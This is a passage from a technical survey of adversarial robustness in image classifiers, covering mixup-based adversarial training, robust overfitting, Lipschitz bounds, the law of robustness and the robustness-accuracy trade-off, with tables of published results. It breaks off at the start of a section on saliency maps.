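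Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, combined mixup with a real search for adversarial examples. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the mixup loss on a batch of unaltered images.
2. Attack each original image with seven-step PGD.
3. Mix the attacked images with one another, mix their labels by the same weights, and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the network's weights.

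If PGD finds the perturbations δ_i and δ_j, the blend of the two attacked images is

λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j + [λδ_i + (1 − λ)δ_j].

The part in square brackets is the perturbation of the blend. It never exceeds the radius ε, but it is usually not the worst perturbation for the blend, because PGD computed δ_i and δ_j for the original images. For example, if one perturbation raises a pixel by ε and the other lowers it by ε, they cancel at λ = 0.5.

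The table compares this method with adversarial training that also averages the losses on unaltered and attacked images. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | With mixup | With manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 87.7% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 45.1% | 93.5% / 44.8% |
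| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.9% / 39.0% | 89.9% / 38.4% | 89.7% / 38.2% |
| SVHN, wide residual network | 93.9% / 46.5% | 96.5% / 41.6% | 96.6% / 47.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 45.6% | 96.4% / 45.4% | 96.4% / 45.9% |

Mixing raised accuracy on unaltered images in every case, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Robust accuracy stayed within a point of its level under adversarial training alone, except on SVHN, where ordinary mixup lowered it by 5 points in the wide network. Mixup appeared to add robustness against FGSM, as it does without adversarial training. For the wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy against FGSM rose from 58.1% to 66.2%.

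The number of attack steps can change which method looks better. With ResNet-18 at ε = 5/255, adversarial training with mixup was more accurate than adversarial training alone under a five-step attack (58.7% vs. 57.7%), but less accurate under a 1,000-step attack (54.4% vs. 56.2%). Manifold mixup kept a very small lead over adversarial training alone.

The effect of mixup also depends on the attack radius. At ε = 2/255, the ResNet-18 with mixup had higher robust accuracy than the one without it (74.4% compared with 71.5%), but at ε = 10/255 its robust accuracy was lower (21.5% compared with 25.3%). As far as PGD could measure, the mixup network therefore classified more images correctly with a margin above 2/255, but fewer with a margin above 10/255.

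Lamb and colleagues proved that the mixup loss on attacked images is approximately an upper bound on an adversarial loss with an additional perturbation. The proof extends the earlier theorem about mixup alone and has the same weakness. It suggests that mixup preserves the effect of adversarial training, but gives no reason to expect a wider margin.

Adversarial training spreads the hidden states of each class over more directions, while manifold mixup concentrates them in fewer. Lamb and colleagues measured this spread on MNIST by dividing the sum of the hidden states' singular values by the largest one. For images of the digit 5, the result was 3.7 with standard training, 2.7 with manifold mixup and 6.8 with PGD training. The order was the same for all ten digits. The researchers suggested that the wider spread may explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and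 that manifold mixup helps by counteracting the spread.

### Adversarial vertex mixup

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) introduces AVmixup, which mixes each training image with a perturbed version of itself rather than with another image. The method finds a PGD perturbation δ for an image x and extends it by a factor γ to a point called the adversarial vertex, x + γδ. It then trains on a random point between x and the vertex, with a label that is less certain the closer the point is to the vertex.

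In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was 2, so the vertex was twice as far from the image as the training attack could reach. In the label, the correct class has a probability of 1 at the image and 0.1 at the vertex, and the other nine classes share the rest equally, so all ten classes tie at the vertex. At the original adversarial example, halfway to the vertex, the correct class has a probability of 0.55 and every other class has 0.05. A network that fitted these labels exactly would predict the correct class up to the vertex and change its probabilities gradually, which would also give it a thick boundary in that direction.

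Lee and colleagues compared AVmixup with ordinary adversarial training and with adversarial training on softened labels, which give the correct class a probability of 0.8. All three used the same wide residual network at ε = 8/255. The CW attack in the last column takes PGD steps on a different loss, based on the gap between logits.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | Twenty-step PGD | Twenty-step CW |
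|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.9% | 62.7% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial, softened labels | 87.3% | 66.1% | 53.5% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| AVmixup | 93.2% | 78.3% | 62.7% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

AVmixup is more accurate than ordinary adversarial training by 15.0 percentage points under ten-step PGD, 11.9 under twenty-step PGD and only 6.3 under CW. Softened labels alone account for about half of the CW gain. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that AVmixup may not withstand attacks that differ from those used in training, which they said was because it relies on straight lines between points.

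Combining AVmixup with Feature Scatter, a method that generates more varied adversarial examples, gave 82.3% accuracy under twenty-step PGD and 71.9% under twenty-step CW on CIFAR-10. These figures may overstate the network's robustness. In the best setting, the labels gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 at the unaltered image and 0.7 at the vertex, so training encouraged the network to become more confident in the direction of the attack. This could mislead an attack that follows the gradient from the original image. Changing the probability at the vertex to 0.3 lowered accuracy under PGD to 57.7%. On CIFAR-100, the network was slightly more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, which is another sign that the attack was not finding the worst perturbations.

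### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks well before adversarial training ends and then falls, while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on four datasets. It is distinct from the catastrophic overfitting that occurs in one-step adversarial training.

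| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Highest robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the decline began soon after the first drop in the learning rate. Lowering the rate more gradually smoothed the curve and reduced the peak, but did not remove the decline.

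Early stopping, which uses the version of the network saved near its peak robust accuracy, avoids most of the later drop. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point for a ResNet-18. The chosen version reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 percentage points below the best value at any time during training.

In the earlier comparison, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, almost 10 percentage points more than ordinary adversarial training. Much of that apparent advantage came from when training stopped, not from the different loss. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% on the same architecture and under the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

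Mixup reduced robust overfitting but did not improve on early stopping. At the end of training, the best mixup setting gave 50.9% robust accuracy and the best cutout setting gave 51.2%, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone. Weak settings did not prevent the overfitting, and strong ones made it harder for the network to fit the training data.

### Why weight averaging makes augmentation useful

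Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that mixup and CutMix can improve robustness if the final network uses a running average of the weights from training. After each training step, the average keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the new weights. This resembles combining the predictions of networks from different times in training, provided that the output changes almost linearly with the weights.

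Averaging works best if the networks are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes their accuracy unequal because networks from later in training are worse. In runs without averaging, mixup and CutMix prevented this decline, while cutout and ordinary random cropping did not. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run. Their robust accuracy was similar, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

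The main experiments used TRADES on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested the networks with AutoAttack and an additional targeted attack. For a 28-layer wide residual network, random cropping gave 53.7% robust accuracy without weight averaging and 54.4% with it. CutMix reached about 52.5% without averaging, slightly worse than cropping, and 57.5% with averaging. Mixup with averaging gained only 0.9 percentage points over cropping.

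Mixup worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to one of the original images, and robust accuracy fell as α increased. But CutMix and cutout worked best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that averaging two images destroys fine details that a robust network needs, while pasting a patch preserves them within each region. Adversarial training is also more prone to underfitting than standard training, so strong mixing is more likely to harm it.

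CutMix's benefit also depended on the dataset. For the same 28-layer network, it added 2.0 percentage points on TinyImageNet but only 0.5 on SVHN. Many SVHN images contain several digits, so a patch can easily cover the one that determines the label.

### Interval mixup in certified training

Mixup can also help train provably robust networks. Interval bound propagation bounds how far each logit could move when the input varies within an ℓ∞ box. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, a box with centre μ and radii r becomes a box with centre Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Training then minimises the loss for the worst combination of logits within the final bounds. The 1-Lipschitz residual networks described earlier instead build the limit into their layers.

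The resulting bounds on the logit gap are exact for a linear classifier but usually too wide for a network with several layers. For example, if two hidden units both equal x and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero. But the method treats the two units as independent, so if x can change by up to ε in either direction, it gives bounds of −2ε and 2ε.

Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, combined this training with mixup for networks that learn a sequence of tasks. Their interval mixup puts a box around the blend of two images and sets its radius to

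ε′ = |2λ − 1| · ε.

The box's radius is almost ε when the blend is close to one of the original images, and it shrinks to 0.4ε at λ = 0.7 and to zero at λ = 0.5. The loss weights the worst-case losses for the two original labels by λ and 1 − λ, and adds the ordinary mixup loss at the centre of the box. The bounds stay tighter through the network when the box is smaller.

The table gives average accuracy over all tasks after the last one, first without interval mixup and then with it.

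| Dataset | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.6% → 98.3% | 92.9% → 97.9% | 85.6% → 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 in ten tasks | 64.2% → 67.5% | 59.8% → 62.4% | 60.9% → 63.1% |
| Reduced ImageNet in ten tasks | 59.5% → 62.7% | 56.8% → 58.5% | 56.2% → 57.9% |

Interval mixup improved all three measures on the two photograph datasets, although each AutoAttack figure is an average of only two runs. On Rotated MNIST, accuracy rose by 5 percentage points under PGD but fell by almost 3 under AutoAttack. These results cannot be compared with those for ordinary CIFAR classification, because each task has only five or ten classes and the training radius for CIFAR-100 was 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

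Krukowski and colleagues also reported that interval mixup raised verified accuracy, the share of images for which the bounds guarantee a correct prediction throughout the box. They base their claim of smoother decision boundaries on a picture of a two-dimensional toy problem with a few points in each class.

### Residual architecture, scale and data

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated their comparison on residual networks of different sizes. In the names of the wide networks, the first number is the depth and the second is the width multiplier. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with weight averaging.

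| Network | Cropping, unaltered | Cropping, robust | CutMix, unaltered | CutMix, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.1% | 50.5% | 80.6% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.7% | 52.5% | 83.4% | 54.8% |
| Wide 28-10 | 84.3% | 54.4% | 86.1% | 57.5% |
| Wide 34-10 | 84.9% | 55.1% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| Wide 34-20 | 85.8% | 55.7% | 87.8% | 59.3% |
| Wide 70-16 | 86.0% | 57.2% | 87.3% | 60.1% |

CutMix raised robust accuracy in all six networks but lowered accuracy on unaltered images in the two smallest. Larger networks seem better able to fit images that are both mixed and attacked. With cropping, doubling the width of the 34-layer network raised robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and adding six layers to the 28-layer network raised it by 0.7.

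The comparison does not show which balance of depth and width is best, because the larger networks also use more computation. The wide 70-16 network has 267 million weights, while the wide 28-10 has 36 million. The comparison also does not measure the effect of residual connections, since every network has them. Rice and colleagues similarly found that wider residual networks had higher peak robust accuracy, but every width they tested still showed robust overfitting.

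Lamb and colleagues cite an automated search by Cubuk and colleagues (2018), which trained 9,360 small networks to find a better architecture for adversarial training. The resulting network reached 93.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 50.1% under a seven-step PGD attack. Interpolated adversarial training achieved almost the same accuracies, 93.6% and 50.1%, with a standard wide residual network.

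RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests submitted networks with AutoAttack. In 2021, the wide 70-16 network with CutMix reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The previous best entry without external data had reached 57.20%, and the new record has since been broken. The network also used the smooth Swish activation and weight averaging.

Size accounts for most of the difference between the smallest and largest networks in the table. Moving from ResNet-18 to the wide 70-16 network with cropping adds 6.7 percentage points, and switching to CutMix adds another 2.9.

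Additional data can help more than mixing. Rice and colleagues labeled 500,000 extra images with a standard classifier and added them to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With the best stopping point, a ResNet-18 reached 59.8% accuracy under PGD, 6.7 percentage points more than with early stopping alone. This gain is nearly twice the largest CutMix gain in the table, although the PGD test was weaker than the attacks Rebuffi and colleagues used. Rebuffi and colleagues found that 500,000 extra images eliminated robust overfitting in a 28-layer wide network, and that weight averaging then raised robust accuracy further.

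## How smoothness is related to robustness and generalisation

Limiting how steeply a classifier's logits can change guarantees some robustness, but only in proportion to the gap between the two highest logits. The evidence linking smoothness to generalisation, or accuracy on new inputs, consists mostly of correlations across trained networks, and these are not all in the same direction.

### A guaranteed radius from the gap and its slope

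Let F be the logit gap at an input x between the predicted class and one other class, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of that gap in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of length r changes the gap by at most Kr, so no perturbation shorter than F/K can change the decision between those two classes. For example, a gap of 2 and a constant of 5 guarantee a radius of 0.4. With more than two classes, the guaranteed radius for the prediction is the smallest of the radii calculated for each other class.

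For a linear classifier, this radius is exact. The earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has a gap of 2 at the input (1, 1) and a Lipschitz constant of 5, so the radius is 2/5 = 0.4, which is the input's distance from the boundary. In general, F/K is only a lower bound on the distance. For example, the gap F(x) = (x₂ − |x₁|)/√2 from the convex potential layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an absolute value of 0.71 at (0, −1). The bound there is therefore 0.71, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at a distance of 1.

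Designers often know only a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores. The guaranteed radius is then the gap divided by √2·L, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains in a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. The factor √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the winning score and raises a rival's at the same time. For the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that the inequalities behind this result are tight for some functions, so no smaller factor works for every function.

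A small K does not by itself make a classifier robust. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 reduces K from 5 to 0.5, but it also reduces the gap from 2 to 0.2, so the radius stays at 0.4. A network that gives the same scores to every input has K = 0 but no meaningful robustness, because its gaps do not depend on the input. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, reject the Lipschitz constant of the scores as a measure for classifiers and instead divide the gap by it.

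A large gap is equally uninformative without K. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of 0.24 at the same image, although this corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

The guarantee also fails if the program computing it underestimates K. The power method, a common way to calculate a matrix's spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. A sound certificate shows that the prediction stays the same within the radius, whether or not that prediction is correct.

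### The law of robustness

Standard and adversarial training both aim to fit the training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network which also fits the noise in those labels has to be steep somewhere, unless it has a very large number of parameters. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input features and p the number of parameters. If the mean squared error on the training set falls clearly below the noise level, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

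√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but a fit whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d needs about nd.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose every label is +1 or −1 at random, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L.

1. In high dimensions, a function with a small L stays close to its average value at almost all inputs. Either the inputs where it equals +1 or those where it equals −1 therefore have a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
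2. Both labels are common among the n examples, so the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²).
4. A fine grid over p bounded parameters contains roughly e^p functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance of a fit is therefore tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

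CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each. For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of a ResNet-18, √(nd/p) is 3.7. Bringing it down to 1 would take 154 million parameters.

The figure of 3.7 ignores the theorem's constants, which make a large difference. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. If the labels lie between −1 and 1 and the constant that describes the input distribution is 1, the guaranteed minimum steepness for this network is below 0.004. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but as it stands the law describes how steepness scales with size and does not give a useful bound for a particular network.

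The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The labels contain noise, and the network fits some of it.** Training that stops at the noise level escapes the law. Bubeck and Sellke linked this to the success of early stopping against robust overfitting.
- **The inputs satisfy isoperimetry.** This is the property used in step 1, that Lipschitz functions rarely stray far from their average. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have it, as do mixtures of such distributions for the purposes of the theorem. Whether photographs do is an open question.
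- **The output changes gradually with the parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.** Without a limit on their size, a network with three layers can break the law.

The factor d depends on isoperimetry. Peter reports that for arbitrary bounded inputs, Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a bound of order √(n/p) instead, which is 0.07 for the CIFAR-10 example. Their other bound, n^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters, but it is only 1.004 for the same example. If photographs lack isoperimetry, the known theorems hardly constrain an image classifier.

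The Lipschitz constant in the law is the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A network can therefore satisfy the law and still be flat at nearly all real images, so averaging input gradients over a test set does not test the law.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they called "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke took the effective dimension of MNIST to be between 15 and 150, instead of its 784 pixels, and used the law to predict that 1 to 10 million parameters would be needed. The same reasoning for ImageNet gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared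 with the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is smooth. Bubeck and Sellke built a function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits the data smoothly by placing a rounded bump on each training example, but training may not find such a function. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which random features models stayed sensitive to perturbations at any size, while another kind of model met the law's bound once p exceeded about nd.

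For classifiers, von Berg and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. Their theorem again assumes isoperimetry and covers a finite set of classifiers, all of which make some errors on new data. If one of them has a training error well below the lowest error that any of them achieves on new data, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. This bound cannot fall below a minimum that depends on d.

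### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than normally trained ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple setting. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with numbers. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

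With 10,000 weak features, each feature has a mean only 0.1 from zero, but averaging the features shrinks the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average almost always gives the right label. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2, which moves the average from 0.1 to −0.1.

| | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Almost 100% | 90% |
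| Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack | Almost 0% | 90% |
| Typical ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 1 |
| Typical ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 10 | 1 |

Every other classifier has the same problem. The attack can make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. A classifier that is right when the strong feature is wrong must be using the weak features, so the attack can cause it to make errors. A classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 9δ, which is 9% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy.

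The conflict depends on the norm, as the last two rows of the table show. In the ℓ2 norm, the classifier that averages the weak features is more accurate than the one that uses the strong feature, and its boundary is farther from the data, so choosing between them involves no trade-off.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy", which introduced TRADES, also argues for a trade-off. It splits robust error into natural error plus boundary error. Both can be zero if the classes are far enough apart, so this identity alone does not imply a trade-off, but one arises if the classes are too close together. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly along a line and the correct class alternates every 0.1. The perfect classifier then has a boundary within 0.05 of every input, so its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.05 is zero. A classifier that always predicts the same class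 has 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are not this close. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
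| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. Every distance is more than twice the attack radius.

If every point of one class is at least 2r from every point of the other, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists. Let F(x) be the distance from x to the negative class minus its distance to the positive class, divided by 2r, and let the sign of F give the predicted class. Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Since |F(x)| is at least 1 on every real example, the prediction cannot change if the example moves by less than r, in whichever norm measured the distances.

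The theorem requires the full classes to be separate, but the measurements cover only finite samples. This difference is crucial because a sample can pass the separation test even when the trade-off is proven. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one feature, so it tends to be large when there are many features. In the model with 10,000 weak features, where the trade-off is proven, a sample of 50,000 examples would almost certainly contain no pair from opposite classes closer than 4, which is ten times the 0.4 required for an attack radius of 0.2.

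Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They also objected that the proof of Tsipras and colleagues applies only to attacks at least twice the mean of the weak features. That is correct, but the distance between images does not show how large such features are in photographs. The measurements rule out the argument that the images in these datasets are too close together to classify robustly, but do not show that a network can learn to classify new images both accurately and robustly.

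### The role of limited data

A trade-off can also arise because the training set is too small. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a synthetic problem on which adversarial training overfits. Robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites a proof that, for a mixture of two Gaussian distributions and ℓ∞ attacks, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of at least order √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.

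Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also trained networks by several methods and estimated a local Lipschitz constant for each. For every test image, they searched within the attack radius for the point with the largest ratio of output change to distance moved, then averaged these ratios across images. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, with robust accuracy measured against ten-step PGD. The last column is training accuracy minus test accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

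| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz estimate | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 6.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 | 14.2 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 | 16.3 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 | 14.8 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 | 14.5 |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8 | 11.9 |

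The most robust networks had low Lipschitz estimates, but a low estimate did not guarantee robustness. The gradient penalty and TRADES at weight 1 produced almost the same estimate, yet TRADES had twice the robust accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the estimate does not account for the size of the logit gap.

The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and 93.5% of attacked ones. Accuracy and robustness were therefore compatible on the training images, and most of the drop in performance appeared on new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap between training and new images for TRADES and raised its robust accuracy. These results fit the limited-data explanation, but success on the training images does not prove that any classifier could do as well on new ones.

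The loss of accuracy on unaltered images was smaller on other datasets. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the larger of two networks reached 99.6% on unaltered images and 98.7% under attack when trained with TRADES, compared with 99.5% and 86.0% with standard training. On Restricted ImageNet at ε = 0.005, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.5% to 90.3%.

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) also proved that separated data allow a smooth and robust classifier, but argued that the methods then used to limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network underfitted. These methods' robustness guarantees were about as weak on training images as on validation images, and larger networks hardly helped.

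More data has since improved both kinds of method. Brau and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now 74%, achieved by adversarial training on 300 million generated images. For networks with certified robustness, they cite Prach and Lampert (2025), who found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 percentage points.

More data may not close the gap completely. The study that reached 74% fitted a trend that levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. It estimated that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the existing network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is weak evidence for a particular limit, but it suggests that current methods will not remove the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with any practical amount of compute.

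### Input sensitivity and test error

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that smoother networks generalise better. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying width, depth, activation, optimiser and other settings. Most comparisons included only networks with 100% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy could not come from failing to fit the training set.

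Their main measure of sensitivity was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the predicted probabilities with respect to the input, averaged over test images. This measures sensitivity to small random noise, not to the worst perturbation. Networks with lower sensitivity tended to generalise better. Random labels and full-batch training raised sensitivity and harmed generalisation, while data augmentation and ReLU activations did the opposite. Among 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, one of the largest generalised best, so larger networks do not necessarily learn more sensitive functions.

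Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well. As the earlier example with two weights showed, probability gradients depend on confidence as well as slope. With two classes, the measure at one image equals

√2 · p(1 − p) · ‖∇F‖,

where p is the predicted probability of one class and F is the logit gap. For the same logit slope, it is 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. A network can therefore score badly because it is unsure about many test images, which are also the ones it is likely to get wrong. Some of the correlation may come from this uncertainty and not from the smoothness of the underlying function.

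*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) proposes a measure called geometric complexity, which is the average squared size of the logits' input gradients over the training examples. It estimates the Dirichlet energy, the integral of the squared slope. A function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 has an energy of 1, and one that makes the same steady rise over a tenth of that distance has an energy of 10. The paper presents evidence that common training techniques keep geometric complexity low. However, an average over training examples can miss a steep rise between them, as happened with the Taylor expansion of the mixup loss.

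As networks grow, their test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which they can just fit the training set, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found that Lipschitz constants estimated from data also rise and fall with network size, and correlate strongly with test error. We would expect the fall from the law of robustness, because once a network is large enough to fit noisy labels, the minimum steepness decreases as parameters are added.

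In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), Khromov and Singh compared upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In one case, with fully connected ReLU networks on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, both the upper bound and the test loss seemed to start rising again after the second descent. This case is hard to interpret because an upper bound can rise while the true constant does not.

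In 2026, von Berg and colleagues measured the distance from the data to the decision boundary, which avoids the problem of logit scale. They estimated it using an attack with a gradually increasing radius. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all to at least 99% training accuracy. Wider networks had boundaries farther from the data and higher test accuracy, while the size of the weights tracked accuracy less closely. But the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to modern classifiers.

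### Cause or by-product?

Generalisation requires some restriction on what a network does between its training examples. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this by adding a small bump to a network's function. The bump is zero at every training example and changes with the weights in a way that never affects training. The networks with and without the bump have identical training losses and weights at every step, but give different outputs at a test point. So no theory can predict the test output from training behaviour unless it also assumes that there are no such bumps. The proof does not show that the flatter of two networks will be more accurate.

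In the correlational studies, a third factor often changes both smoothness and accuracy. A network that memorises a random label must change its output over a short distance if nearby examples have other labels, and the false label also makes its predictions worse. The steepness then results from the memorised noise and might not cause the errors. Similarly, von Berg and colleagues varied the width of their networks, which can affect accuracy in many ways besides changing the distance to the boundary.

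*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that sensitivity to random noise predicts test loss even when it is measured before training. Because the network has learned nothing at that point, the correlation must come at least partly from the architecture and starting weights. In the same study, dropout and batch normalisation lowered both sensitivity and test loss, but they also change training in other ways, so the lower sensitivity may not have caused the lower loss. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) adds random noise to the input of each layer and proves that, if sharply curved regions are rare enough, suitable noise lowers the largest second derivative of the function averaged over that noise. Here too, any gain in accuracy could come from training on more varied inputs rather than from the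 added smoothness.

Adversarial training provides the clearest evidence against a general causal link between smoothness and better generalisation. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, it reduced the Lipschitz estimate from 426 to 26 but lowered test accuracy by 10 percentage points and widened the generalisation gap from 6.2 to 16.3. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues contrasted this with linear classifiers, where limiting the Lipschitz constant leads to a larger margin and better generalisation.

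Dropout sometimes improved accuracy while making a network less smooth. Adding it to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the Lipschitz estimate from 26 to 32 and accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5% to 85.2%. Adding it to TRADES at weight 6 lowered the estimate from 13 to 8 and barely changed accuracy.

The positive and negative results can both be true because they concern different kinds of smoothness. Novak and colleagues measured the response to random noise, while adversarial training limits the response to the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. In the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, a classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right and is hardly affected by random noise, but it is very sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack. Training it to resist that attack would force it to rely on the strong feature, which would raise its error rate from almost zero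 to 10%.

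## What smoother models do to saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier's prediction. The simplest maps take these scores from the input gradient, so a training method that changes the learned function also changes its maps. A map's stability depends on the function's curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, rather than on its steepness. A linear classifier, however steep, gives neighbouring inputs identical maps because its gradient is the same everywhere.

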